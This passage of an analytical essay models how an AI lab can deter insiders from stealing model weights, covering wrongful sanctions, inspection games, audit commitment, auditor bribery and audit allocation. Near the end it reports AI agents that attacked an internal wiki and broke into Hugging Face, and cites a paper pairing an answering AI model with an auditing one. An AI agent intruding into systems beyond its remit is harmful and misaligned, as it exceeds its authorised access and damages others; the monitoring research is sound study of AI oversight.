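Wrongful sanctions and missed thefts weaken deterrence equally only if employees are risk-neutral. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, showed that wrongful sanctions do more damage when people dislike risk, because an honest person has no stolen gain to offset the loss. The cautious insider from earlier has $15 million and values each doubling of wealth equally. For that person, one extra percentage point of wrongful sanctions weakens deterrence as much as 1.6 points of missed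 thefts. But cautious people are also easier to deter, and the lab could wrongly sanction about 6 per cent of its staff a year before this insider would steal.

Rizzolli and Stanca also tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. Each student chose whether to take €10 from another, knowing how likely thieves and honest players each were to be fined €10. Thieves kept the stolen €10 even if fined. In the first study, with 48 students, 29 per cent stole when every thief and no honest player paid the fine. That rose to 81 per cent when half the thieves escaped the fine, and to 86.5 per cent when all thieves and half the honest players paid it. In the second study, 144 students each made a single choice, and 75 per cent stole when half the thieves escaped the fine, compared with 92 per cent when all thieves and half the honest players paid it.

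The gap between the two kinds of error disappeared when the experimenters adjusted the students' starting money to make theft equally attractive in both cases. This suggests that the students disliked risk and had no special aversion to unjust punishment. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to *p*₀, but it can't show how strongly engineers would respond to a 1 per cent risk, because its error rates were far higher and the fine only equalled the gain, so any error made theft profitable.

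Lando (2004) objected in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that the theory overlooks why the authorities punish an innocent person. A lab may mistake an authorised transfer for a theft, or it may blame the wrong employee for a real theft. An employee could be blamed for a colleague's theft whether or not they also steal, so that risk doesn't change whether stealing is worthwhile. If all the hypothetical lab's wrongful sanctions were of this kind, the gap would return to about 0.336 and the threat would barely be enough to deter theft.

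Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) replied that when the wrong person is convicted, the guilty one also escapes, so deterrence generally still falls. The hypothetical lab's *d* already includes this loss, because it allows for a 12 per cent chance of failing to identify the right person. Lando expected the loss to be small except where an offender frames somebody else. Insiders who can copy the weights through a colleague's account could frame that colleague, so shared accounts are a particular risk.

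### What wrongful sanctions cost the lab

People will work at the lab only if the job is worth taking despite the monitoring and the risk of a wrongful sanction, a requirement economists call a participation constraint. At the hypothetical lab, each honest employee's expected loss from wrongful sanctions, *p*₀*F*, is $120,000 a year, and pay has to cover it. For 200 people, that comes to $24 million a year, four times what the lab spends on audits.

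An employee whose stock vests at $2 million a year is unlikely to quit over $120,000, but a recruit choosing between two similar offers might take it into account. Cautious people would want more than that to accept the risk. The insider with $15 million would pay about $240,000 a year to avoid it.

When the threat is only just strong enough to deter theft, an honest employee's expected loss is

*p*₀*F* = *G* × *p*₀/(*p* − *p*₀).

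At the hypothetical lab, this cost is $4 million × 0.01/0.326, or about $122,700. Extra audits don't change it because they raise *p* and *p*₀ in the same proportion. A larger penalty doesn't change it either, because the lab then needs proportionately fewer audits. The lab can reduce this cost only by getting better at telling thieves from innocent people.

The lab has several ways to make up its $88,000 shortfall. Raising the penalty to $12.27 million would add $540,000 a year to honest staff's expected losses. Three more audits would cost $150,000 and add $600,000 to those losses. Cutting *p*₀ to 0.25 per cent would also make the threat work, but it would reduce honest staff's expected losses from $24 million to $6 million. The lab could put a second investigator on every audit, doubling the audit bill to $12 million, and the reduction in staff losses would still exceed the added cost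 by $12 million. This assumes that the second investigator clears innocent people without also clearing thieves.

*Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analysed the value of reducing such errors. Polinsky and Shavell cite it to support the conclusion that spending on accuracy can be worthwhile, partly because wrongful convictions discourage people from useful activities.

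Raising penalties while cutting audits is especially hard on cautious staff. Suppose the hypothetical lab raised the penalty to $14 million and cut its audits from 120 to 103, leaving *p*₀*F* at about $120,000. The lab would save $850,000 on audits, but the cautious insider would now pay about $344,000 to avoid the risk of a wrongful sanction, which would leave them only $1 million. If all 200 employees were this cautious, the extra risk would cost them a total of about $21 million a year.

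### Choosing an alarm threshold

Auditors also have to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm, which involves the same trade-off as setting the pass mark for a polygraph.

Suppose each audit of the hypothetical lab's staff produces a suspicion score. The scores of thieves and innocent people follow bell curves of the same width, but the thieves' average is 2.56 standard deviations higher. Sanctions follow 80 per cent of alarms, whether or not the alarms are correct. With the right alarm threshold, this model reproduces the lab's current figures, shown in the second row of the table.

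| Audited innocent people who trigger an alarm | Audited thieves who trigger an alarm | Deterrent, (*p* − *p*₀)*F* | Honest staff's expected losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | $3.36 million | $11.5 million |
| 2.1% | 70% | $3.91 million | $24 million |
| 5% | 82% | $4.44 million | $58 million |
| 10% | 90% | $4.61 million | $115 million |
| 25% | 97% | $4.15 million | $288 million |
| 50% | 99% | $2.85 million | $576 million |

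Deterrence is strongest when the alarm threshold is set so that about 10 per cent of audited innocent people trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold further adds more wrongful sanctions than correct ones per person audited. If the lab lowered it until half of the innocent people it audited were accused, it would catch nearly every thief it audited but deter theft less than it does now.

The lab doesn't need the strongest deterrent if a cheaper one is enough. Lowering the alarm threshold until the false-alarm rate is about 2.4 per cent would deter a $4 million theft, but it would add $3.6 million to honest staff's yearly losses, compared with $750,000 in total for the three extra audits. The difference arises because more audits produce cases of the same average quality, whereas a lower threshold adds only cases with weaker evidence (Kaplow 2012, *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*). At the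 current threshold, a thief is 34 times as likely as an innocent person to trigger an alarm, but for the extra alarms from a slightly lower threshold, the ratio is only six or seven.

Kaplow used the same reasoning to argue for larger penalties. If the lab raises both the penalty and the evidence threshold, it can deter theft equally well while punishing fewer innocent people. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the hypothetical lab would need a penalty of $14.3 million. Honest staff's expected losses would then be $13.7 million a year, compared with $24.5 million if the lab raised only the penalty. However, the lab may be unable to impose a loss as large as $14.3 million on anyone.

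The table assumes that all thieves are equally easy to detect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a game in which the inspector fixes a false-alarm rate and assumes that the violator will use whichever method is most likely to escape detection. The inspector then picks the test that misses the fewest violations by that method, and repeats this for other false-alarm rates before choosing one. A lab that follows this approach should set its threshold using staged thefts by the route that is hardest to detect.

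### When extra audits harm only honest staff

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) showed in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* that a firm can audit too much even if audits are free. In their model, a firm accepts or rejects applicants, some of whom can fake a qualification. An audit rate of *p* catches a faker with probability *p* and wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability *αp*, where *α* is less than 1. Let *u* be the value of being accepted, *c* the cost of faking, and Δ the difference in value between being accepted and being caught. Faking stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches (*u* − *c*)/Δ, and honest applicants give up when *p* passes *u*/(*α*Δ). Between those rates, extra audits produce more false accusations without deterring any more faking.

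The hypothetical lab has a similar range. At an audit rate of *a*, each honest employee expects to lose $200,000 × *a* a year. If the job is worth $150,000 a year more to them than their next-best option, they will leave once the rate passes 0.75, so the lab has to keep its audit rate between 0.61 and 0.75. If that advantage is less than about $122,700 a year, no audit rate both deters theft and keeps honest staff.

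In the model, an applicant who decides not to fake can stay away and avoid all risk of a false accusation, so errors don't weaken deterrence. But an AI lab employee who decides not to steal still faces audits, which is why the hypothetical lab needs an audit rate of 0.61 instead of 0.595. Employees' gains from theft also vary. An audit rate above 0.61 is wasteful if everyone would gain $4 million, but a rate of 0.77 would also deter someone who would gain $5 million. Because the lab could permanently lose control of the weights in a single theft, it may have good reason to accept more false accusations.

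Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also proved that a firm will choose the largest penalty allowed and as little detection as possible if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations. A planner who counts that harm may prefer a smaller penalty and more detection. A lab bears the harm if it has to pay staff more to compensate them for it, but staff who don't know *p*₀ may not ask for the right amount.

This result seems to conflict with Kaplow's argument for large penalties because the two models rest on different assumptions. Kaplow lets the evidence required for a sanction rise with the penalty and assumes people care only about their average loss. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti keep the ratio of false to correct flags fixed and assume the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. Their assumption about harm fits AI labs better, since a wrongful sanction could take most of an employee's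 wealth. But a lab can demand stronger evidence before imposing its harshest penalties, as Kaplow recommends. Neither model has been tested on a lab's staff.

### Signs of failure

The table lists ways in which deterrence can fail when a thief keeps the gain, along with signs that a lab could look for.

| Problem | Condition | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is larger than the penalty | *G* > *F* | Recruiters offer more than an employee could lose |
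| The penalty has shrunk | *F* < *G*/(*p* − *p*₀), or $12.27 million at the hypothetical lab | People with access have little unvested stock or are about to leave |
| The lab audits too rarely | *p* − *p*₀ is below *G*/*F* now but would exceed it if the lab audited everyone | Most staged thefts escape because nobody examined the records |
| Audits can't separate thieves from innocent staff | *p* − *p*₀ would be below *G*/*F* even if the lab audited everyone | Audits accuse ordinary staff nearly as often as staged thieves |
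| The alarm threshold is too low | Raising it would reduce *p*₀ more than *p* | Reviews overturn many sanctions |
| The alarm threshold is too high | Lowering it would raise *p* enough to deter theft | Auditors notice staged thefts but dismiss the evidence as too weak |
| The lab avoids punishing people | *s* is too low | Employees caught in serious breaches resign quietly and keep their stock |
| Staff doubt the threat | Their own estimate of *p* − *p*₀ is below *G*/*F* | In anonymous surveys, staff say that thieves would probably escape |
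| Honest staff won't accept the risk | *p*₀*F* exceeds the job's advantage over the next-best option | People give up access to the weights or leave, and blame the audits |

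## Making audits credible when the lab cannot bind itself

Audits deter only employees who expect the lab to carry them out. The hypothetical lab spends $6 million a year on 120 audits. If the audits deter everyone, they will find nothing, and whoever controls the budget will eventually question the spending. The lab could stop auditing without losing any deterrence until its staff noticed, at which point theft would be worth the risk again.

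Economists call this problem limited commitment. The lab can announce audits or punishments but cannot bind itself to carry them out. Contracts offer little help. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, notes that many real contracts let an employer check on staff but leave the frequency to the employer. If the checks are random, neither staff nor a court can easily tell whether the employer kept the promised odds. An employee who goes a year without an audit may not know whether this was chance or the lab has stopped auditing.

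### The inspection game

An inspection game is a model in which one side chooses whether to check and the other whether to violate, each anticipating the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs for the hypothetical lab and one employee, in millions of dollars. The payoffs exclude wrongful sanctions. They also exclude the theft's harm to the lab, because that harm is the same whether or not the lab audits. In this model, a punished thief keeps the gain.

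| | The lab audits | The lab doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| The employee steals | Employee −2.72, lab +6.95 | Employee +4, lab 0 |
| The employee stays honest | Employee 0, lab −0.05 | Employee 0, lab 0 |

An audited thief gains $4 million but has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of losing $12 million, for an average loss of $2.72 million. The lab pays $50,000 for the audit and has a 0.7 chance of a catch worth $10 million.

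No cell in the table is stable. If the lab is sure to audit, the employee stays honest. If the employee is sure to stay honest, the lab saves money by not auditing. The employee then steals, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random between its two options, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its own two.

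Let *t* be the chance that an employee steals in a given year. An audit then brings the lab *t* × 0.7 × $10 million on average and costs $50,000. The two are equal when

*t* = 50,000/(0.7 × 10,000,000) = 0.0071.

The lab would stop auditing if employees stole less often than that, and would audit everyone if they stole more often. The audit rate *a* must also leave the employee indifferent between stealing and not stealing, so the expected penalty, *a* × 0.56 × $12 million, must equal the $4 million gain. This gives an audit rate of 0.595.

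Each employee therefore steals with a probability of about 0.7 per cent a year. Among 200 employees, that means 1.4 expected thefts a year and a 76 per cent chance of at least one. The lab carries out 119 audits on average, one fewer than the 120 that would deter everybody.

This result makes sense even if nobody chooses at random. Employees differ slightly in what they would gain and in how likely they think punishment is, so when the audit rate falls a little, theft becomes worthwhile for a few of them. The lab's managers could also misjudge the risk. Because there is no confirmed public case of stolen weights, they might put the yearly chance of theft well below 0.7 per cent and stop auditing, which would raise the true chance.

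### The paradox of penalties

Suppose the lab doubles the penalty to $24 million. Nobody would steal at the old audit rate, so the lab cuts its audits until theft is just worthwhile again. The audit rate halves and the theft rate does not change. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, found the same result for criminals and the police. Becker had treated the chance of punishment as fixed, whereas Tsebelis let the police respond to what criminals do. He concluded that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police.

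The next table changes one of the hypothetical lab's figures at a time.

| Change | Audit rate | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| The penalty doubles to $24 million | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| The gain rises to $6 million | 0.89 | 1.4 |
| The chance of a sanction after detection falls to 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| The cost of an audit halves to $25,000 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Catching a thief becomes worth $20 million to the lab | 0.60 | 0.7 |
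| The chance that an audit finds a theft rises to 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.1 |

The employee's gain and penalty affect only how often the lab audits, and the lab's costs and rewards affect only how often the employee steals. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect. Better detection changes both rates because both sides' expected payoffs depend on it.

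The $10 million is only what a catch is worth to the lab, and a stolen model could also harm people outside it. If a catch were worth $100 million to everyone affected, a lab that counted all of that would keep auditing until thefts fell to one every seven years, while a lab that counted only its own losses would stop much sooner.

False accusations can also discourage a lab from auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to a pair of AI models, one that answers questions and one that audits the answers. In its formula, a larger penalty to the auditor for each false alarm raises the equilibrium rate of bad answers. In the same way, a lab's losses from false accusations raise the rate of theft. Suppose the lab wrongly sanctions one in 60 of the innocent people it audits, as in the earlier example, and each case costs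 it $3 million in legal fees and compensation. The average cost of auditing an innocent person then doubles to $100,000, and theft roughly doubles too. Wrongful sanctions also weaken employees' incentive to stay honest, which this estimate leaves out.

### What binding commitment is worth

If the lab could bind itself to an audit rate of 0.6, nobody facing these payoffs would steal. The audits would cost $6 million a year and find no thefts.

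The lab that cannot bind itself spends almost as much on audits, about $5.95 million a year, but still has thefts. On average, it catches 0.6 thieves a year and misses 0.8. If each missed theft costs it $10 million, it loses $8.3 million a year to theft, which brings its total cost to $14.3 million. Binding commitment would save it $8.3 million a year with only one more audit, because the lab could no longer cut back on audits when theft disappears.

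### Objections to the paradox

*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that the paradox disappears if the enforcer moves first and sticks to its announced policy. A heavier penalty then lets the lab deter theft with fewer audits, as in Becker's model. The paper also shows that when neither side moves first, the paradox holds only if people choose among a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small.

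Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, considered an enforcer who can't commit to an audit rate and offenders who can choose among several degrees of violation. Small changes in fines don't affect how often people offend, but a large one can change which offence they choose. Suppose the hypothetical lab's employees could also steal research notes, gaining $500,000 and risking a $2 million penalty. An audit rate of 0.45 deters that theft, so at 0.6 employees are tempted only by the weights. If the lab doubles the penalty for stealing weights, its audit rate falls only to 0.45, because employees would take the notes at any lower rate. With the doubled penalty, a rate of 0.45 also deters theft of the weights. If catching a notes thief is worth $1 million to the lab, the new equilibrium has no thefts of weights and about 14 thefts of notes a year. Most labs would accept that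 exchange, so heavy penalties for the worst offence can be useful even without commitment.

The lab also plays this game every year, and William Bianco objected to one-shot models of such repeated games in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). A lab that skips its audits for a year saves $6 million. If its staff find out and never trust it again, it loses $8.3 million in every later year, a present value of $83 million at a 10 per cent discount rate. A patient lab would therefore keep its promise to audit. But reputation works only if employees can see whether the audits took place, and a manager who expects to have left by the time they notice may not care about the later losses.

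*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) also argues that the paradox is misleading for tax evasion, because the two sides' payoffs are linked. A tax authority that collects larger fines has more reason to audit. A lab that cancels a thief's stock could have a similar incentive. If the hypothetical lab kept $8 million from each thief it punished, on top of the $10 million that a catch is already worth, expected thefts would fall from 1.4 a year to 0.9. As with deferred pay, though, the lab would also profit from finding innocent people guilty.

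### Laboratory tests

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Heiko Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experiment to test these predictions. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half could pay 5 points to inspect one person, and received 10 points for catching a thief. The fine was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. The first experiment started with the low fine and the second with the high one.

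The table compares the equilibrium predictions with the range covering the middle half of the rounds.

| | Prediction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The higher fine reduced inspection, as Tsebelis predicted, but by much less than the theory implies. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. Rauhut and Junker reproduced the pattern with simulated players whose decisions were about half random. They conclude that punishment deters crime because people don't reason as strategically as the theory assumes.

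This is some reassurance for a lab that relies on heavy penalties. However, an organisation that reviews its spending every year may behave more like the theory's calculating inspector than volunteers in an experiment do. Simulated players with no randomness went through large swings, in which inspection fell when theft was rare and recovered after theft had spread. A lab can't rely on getting inspection right on average, because it could permanently lose its weights in one bad year.

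In other laboratory games, participants acting as employers could reward or punish workers with or without inspecting them. Rewards worked better than punishments, and employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. An AI lab can use rewards to encourage careful handling of files, but it would struggle to offer each of 200 people enough to compete with a $4 million bribe.

### Paying for audits with penalties on honest people

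Some economists have asked what contract an organisation should write if it knows it can't commit to audits. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studied a buyer who hires a producer without knowing the producer's costs. A low-cost producer is tempted to claim high costs and collect a larger payment. The contract has to give the producer a reason to comply and the buyer a reason to audit. Khalil found that a buyer who can't commit to audits carries them out more often than one who can.

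That finding doesn't apply directly to the hypothetical lab. Its audit rate is about 0.6 with or without commitment, because the employee's gain and penalty determine the rate in both cases. Khalil's buyer can also change how much it orders from the producer, but a lab has no equivalent way to adjust a theft.

Pollrich (2015), in *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, used a similar model to show that two standard results about contracts with commitment can fail without it. The first is that any penalty in the best contract is as large as possible, since larger penalties allow fewer audits. The second is that more accurate audits are better. Both can fail because, without commitment, penalties also give the buyer a reason to audit.

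In one of his contracts, an honest high-cost producer who is audited pays a penalty equal to the audit's cost, *c*, while a liar pays the maximum penalty, *P*. The buyer compensates honest high-cost producers in advance by raising the price it pays them by the audit rate times *c*. Because the penalty covers the cost of auditing an honest producer, the buyer is willing to audit even when it expects to find no lies. If a share *φ* of producers have low costs, this contract beats one without audits whenever *φP* is greater than *c*.

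If the hypothetical lab applied the scheme literally, it would charge everyone it audits $50,000, whatever the result, and raise all salaries by 0.6 × $50,000, or $30,000 a year. The raises and the audits would each cost $6 million, and the fees would bring in $6 million. The lab would pay no more than it would with binding commitment and would save nothing by skipping an audit, so in theory the scheme works for theft too.

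In practice, few employees would agree to be charged $50,000 when an audit finds them innocent, and employment law may forbid it. The lab could get the same effect by instead depositing $6 million with an outside trustee at the start of the year. The trustee would release $50,000 to the lab for each completed audit and give whatever remained to charity, so skipping an audit would save the lab nothing. The lab could still decline to make the next year's deposit, so a deposit covering several years would bind it better.

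Pollrich's argument for inaccurate audits applies less well to the lab. In his model, the worst outcome for the buyer is an inflated bill. The buyer also collects the whole penalty, so an audit that sometimes wrongly flags an honest producer can raise enough to cover its own cost. The hypothetical lab can collect at most the $8 million in cancelled stock from each person it punishes, because a prison sentence or a ruined career brings it no money. To cover a $50,000 audit, it would have to punish one in 160 of the innocent people it audits, or three people every four years. On average, staff would lose $9 million a year and the lab would collect $6 million. The errors would also leave the threat $13,000 short of the amount needed to deter theft.

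A lab that can't commit to audits also has a reason to carry them out throughout the year instead of waiting to see whether it needs them. Strausz compared checks made while an employee acts with checks made after the employer has seen some results. Good results make the employer less willing to check. Suppose half of all thefts of weights came to light on their own within a year. By December, an employee not linked to any theft would be only half as likely to be a thief as the lab had thought in January. Auditing such employees would then pay for itself only if staff stole at a rate of at least about 1.4 per cent.

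### Committing to punish

A lab that catches a thief faces the same temptation again, because letting the thief resign quietly can look sensible in every case. Prosecution may expose the lab's secrets in court, embarrass it in front of investors and occupy its managers for years, and it doesn't bring the weights back. The main benefit is that other employees will take the threat of prosecution seriously, but the lab may discount that heavily in the middle of a crisis.

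If the hypothetical lab never went to court, thieves would lose only their $8 million in stock, and deterring theft would take 179 audits a year instead of 120, at an extra cost of about $3 million. If the lab also let most thieves keep their stock, more audits might not help, because even auditing everyone every year fails to deter a $4 million theft once the chance that a detected thief is punished falls below 0.48.

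A promise to prosecute puts little burden on the lab if staff believe it, because the lab seldom has to keep it. To make the promise believable, the lab could add a term to its stock grants that cancels them automatically if an arbitrator finds that the employee committed theft. It could also instruct an outside law firm in advance to report any suspected theft of weights to the police, so that managers don't make the decision under pressure. Prosecutors would still decide whether to bring charges.

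The evidence on how AI companies behave is mixed. The recording-device case quickly reached the FBI, so OpenAI evidently did not settle for a quiet departure. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm an attack by its AI agents on a wiki until after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say what it had known or when. That case did not involve employee theft, but it suggests that a company may prefer silence when an incident would embarrass it.

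### OpenAI's internal security warnings

A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express, gives a rare account of how a frontier lab weighs security against speed. Five people familiar with OpenAI said that employees had been raising concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about these concerns. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

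Most of the complaints concerned access. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects. Three people also said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions show that this programme works. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

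The report supports the assumption that audits cost a lab more than the auditors' salaries, though most of its sources are anonymous and it doesn't show that OpenAI promised to audit its staff and then skipped the audits. If each of the hypothetical lab's audits also delayed $50,000 worth of research, the lab would tolerate twice as much theft before it found audits worthwhile. The delay would matter more to a company racing its rivals or preparing to sell shares to the public.

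The timing of OpenAI's responses also resembles the inspection game, in which the lab checks more once violations appear. In August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and outside researchers entered its internal systems, an executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced its next "security sprint", in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use its models to test its defences. These steps may well make theft harder, but the sprint is temporary, and the announcement doesn't commit the company to any particular rate of checking its own staff.

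### Making audits harder to skip

The simplest remedy is for the lab to promise a fixed number of audits instead of a probability. A court can't easily verify that each employee faced a 60 per cent chance of an audit, but an accountant can verify that the lab drew 120 of its 200 employees by lot and has 120 finished reports. The lab could publish the number of audits completed every year, which would also correct employees who underestimate the risk of being audited.

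Publishing the audit total may have a drawback. In *Mediated Audits* (2015), Pollrich cites work by Lang and Wambach showing that an insurer may do better by keeping customers uncertain about how often it checks claims. Uncertainty would help a lab if it made every employee expect frequent audits, but at the hypothetical lab, one employee who expects audits to be rare may be enough to lose the weights. The lab can publish the total and keep secret whom it will audit next.

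Counting reports doesn't measure how carefully auditors looked. Even a slight drop in audit quality would stop the hypothetical lab's threat from deterring theft, and nobody could tell from the annual total. Staged thefts can reveal such a drop, and they give auditors something to find when a successful programme would otherwise leave them searching for thefts that never happen.

A lab can also hand the decision to people who don't benefit from cutting the budget. Pollrich describes a result by Melumad and Mookherjee, in which a government does as well as it could with full commitment by delegating tax audits to a separate agency and controlling that agency's budget. The equivalent at a lab would be an audit unit that reports to the board and can't spend its money on anything else. At OpenAI, this unit could be part of the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members include Paul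 Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

Outside auditors are further from the lab's budget pressures, though a firm that wants its contract renewed may avoid reporting bad news. They also need access to sensitive records, which makes them new insiders. According to Pollrich, Khalil and Lawarrée found a case for external audits when an organisation can't bind itself and its internal auditor might collude with staff. Pollrich questions how general such results are, because they rely on simple contracts that may not be the best available.

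A legal duty to audit would change the lab's payoffs directly. The general duty in the EU's Code of Practice doesn't specify a number of audits. If a law set a minimum number and a regulator checked every year, a fine of slightly more than $50,000 for each missing audit would be enough to stop the hypothetical lab from skipping any. If the regulator checked one year in five, the fine would have to exceed $250,000. The regulator might also be tempted to stop checking labs that always comply, but less so than the lab, because counting reports costs much less than auditing 120 people.

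### Auditors' pay and collusion

Tsebelis's conclusion suggests rewarding auditors for catching thieves. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, takes the opposite view. Such a reward could give auditors a reason to audit too little. Suppose an auditor at the hypothetical lab sets the audit rate and earns a bonus for every real thief caught. At 120 audits, nobody steals, so the auditor earns no bonus. At 118 audits, theft is profitable for anyone with a $4 million offer, and the auditor catches about 41 per cent of those who accept.

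Bonuses for finding staged thefts avoid this problem, provided someone else sets the audit rate. They can also be much smaller than bonuses for finding real thefts. Suppose examining a record carefully costs an auditor $1,000 worth of extra effort. If 0.7 per cent of records contain a real theft and careful work finds 70 per cent of them, the bonus must be about $200,000 per find to make the effort worthwhile. If one record in ten contains a staged theft, about $14,300 per find is enough.

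An auditor who finds a real theft may take a bribe to hide it. At the hypothetical lab, a detected thief with a 0.8 chance of losing $12 million would pay up to $9.6 million to suppress the report, if the buyer of the weights supplied the money. Doubling the penalty would double the maximum bribe, so punishing thieves more harshly gives auditors more reason to accept one.

Spengler (2012) added bribery to the inspection game and found that a higher penalty for the official reduces corruption, while a higher penalty for the person offering the bribe increases it. In the second case, people offer fewer bribes, but officials return the favour so much more often that corruption rises overall. For a lab, this suggests putting more of an auditor's pay at risk, for example through the kind of bond that Becker and Stigler proposed for police officers.

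Assigning two auditors at random to each case would force a thief to bribe both. The lab can also offer its auditors fake bribes, as part of the integrity tests that RAND recommends at SL4. Suppose an auditor who accepts a fake bribe gets no money and loses $3 million in pay and future earnings. Accepting a $9.6 million offer then loses money on average if at least 77 per cent of such offers are fake. The hypothetical lab catches 0.6 thieves a year when it can't commit to its audits, so two fake offers a year would be enough even if all of them offered bribes.

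## Choosing whom, what and when to audit

The hypothetical lab pays for 120 audits a year and has so far spread them evenly over 200 people, each of whom would gain $4 million from theft. In practice, some employees could gain far more than others, some files are worth more than others, and what an audit can find depends on when it takes place.

### Spreading audits across people and files

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies how to divide a limited number of audits. Its main example is a hospital whose staff might look at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital, as the defender, commits to an audit rate for each target and to a level of punishment. The attacker learns both and attacks whichever target offers the most given those choices. A lab may not keep to the rates it announces, but it can use this model to work out which rates are worth announcing.

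An attacker who chooses target *i* expects

*p*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*U*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the chance of an audit, *x* is the punishment, and *A*ᵢ and *U*ᵢ are what the attack is worth with and without an audit. Blocki and colleagues proved that, leaving aside some extreme cases, the best plan makes every target that the defender audits equally tempting. It leaves a target unaudited only if that target is no more tempting than the others even without audits. If one audited target were less tempting than the rest, the defender could move some of its audits to the target under attack.

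Suppose the hypothetical lab's staff consist of 50 engineers, who could each gain $6 million by stealing the weights, and 150 researchers, who could each gain $3 million. A thief keeps the gain, but an audited thief loses an average of $6.72 million (0.56 × $12 million).

| | Audits if spread evenly | Thief's expected profit | Audits if weighted by gain | Thief's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
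| 50 engineers | 30 | $1.97 million | 45 | −$48,000 |
| 150 researchers | 90 | −$1.03 million | 67 | −$2,000 |
| Total | 120 | | 112 | |

Spreading audits evenly means auditing researchers more often than necessary to deter them, while every engineer still has a reason to steal. Allocating audits in proportion to what each person would gain from stealing deters both groups with eight fewer audits. The number required is the sum of everyone's gains divided by $6.72 million, the largest gain that a yearly audit can deter. Here the gains total $750 million, so the number is about 112. This works only if nobody's gain exceeds $6.72 million.

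The same method applies to files. Suppose each employee could steal either the current model, worth $4 million to them, or last year's, worth $500,000, and each audit covers access to only one of the two. With 80 audits, the lab should spend all of them on the current model, because even then it remains the more tempting target. The lab should start checking last year's model only when it has more than about 104 audits, and it needs 134 to deter both thefts.

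Blocki and colleagues also let the defender choose the punishment, and assumed that a harsher one does some harm even if nobody offends, for example by making the workplace fearful. That harm gives the lab a reason not to follow Becker's argument for ever larger penalties. With 200 people who would each gain $4 million, raising the penalty from $12 million to $13 million would let the lab run about nine fewer audits a year, saving $460,000. If the higher penalty cost the lab more than that in lost productivity or harder recruitment, the lab would do better to keep the lower one.

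### When there are too few audits

Suppose the lab with 50 engineers and 150 researchers can run only 90 audits. If it splits them so that theft is equally tempting to both groups, it audits 39 engineers and 51 researchers, and each of the 200 people would still gain roughly $700,000 or more by stealing.

That is the right plan against a single recruiter who can approach only one employee and will look for the most profitable. It is a poor plan if all 200 people decide separately whether to steal, because it deters none of them. The lab could instead use 45 audits to deter the engineers and 45 to deter 100 of the researchers, as long as those researchers know they are in the group the lab is watching.

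Police use a similar approach when they concentrate enforcement on one road or one week. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that crackdowns at random times or places can be the best use of limited resources, and found support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding. The police benefit whenever some drivers slow down, but the lab benefits much less from deterring 150 researchers out of 200, because one of the other 50 can still take the weights. The lab should therefore withdraw access from the 50 it can't audit often enough.

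### Giving fewer people access

If fewer people have access to the weights, the same number of audits can cover each of them more often. The table divides the same 120 audits among smaller groups, with the penalty back at the standard $12 million. It assumes that repeated audits of one person are independent, which is optimistic if those audits all use the same logs.

| People with access | Audits per person a year | Chance of sanction, *p* | Largest gain deterred if the thief keeps it |
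|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.6 | 0.34 | $4.0 million |
| 120 | 1 | 0.56 | $6.7 million |
| 60 | 2 | 0.73 | $8.7 million |
| 20 | 6 | 0.80 | $9.6 million |

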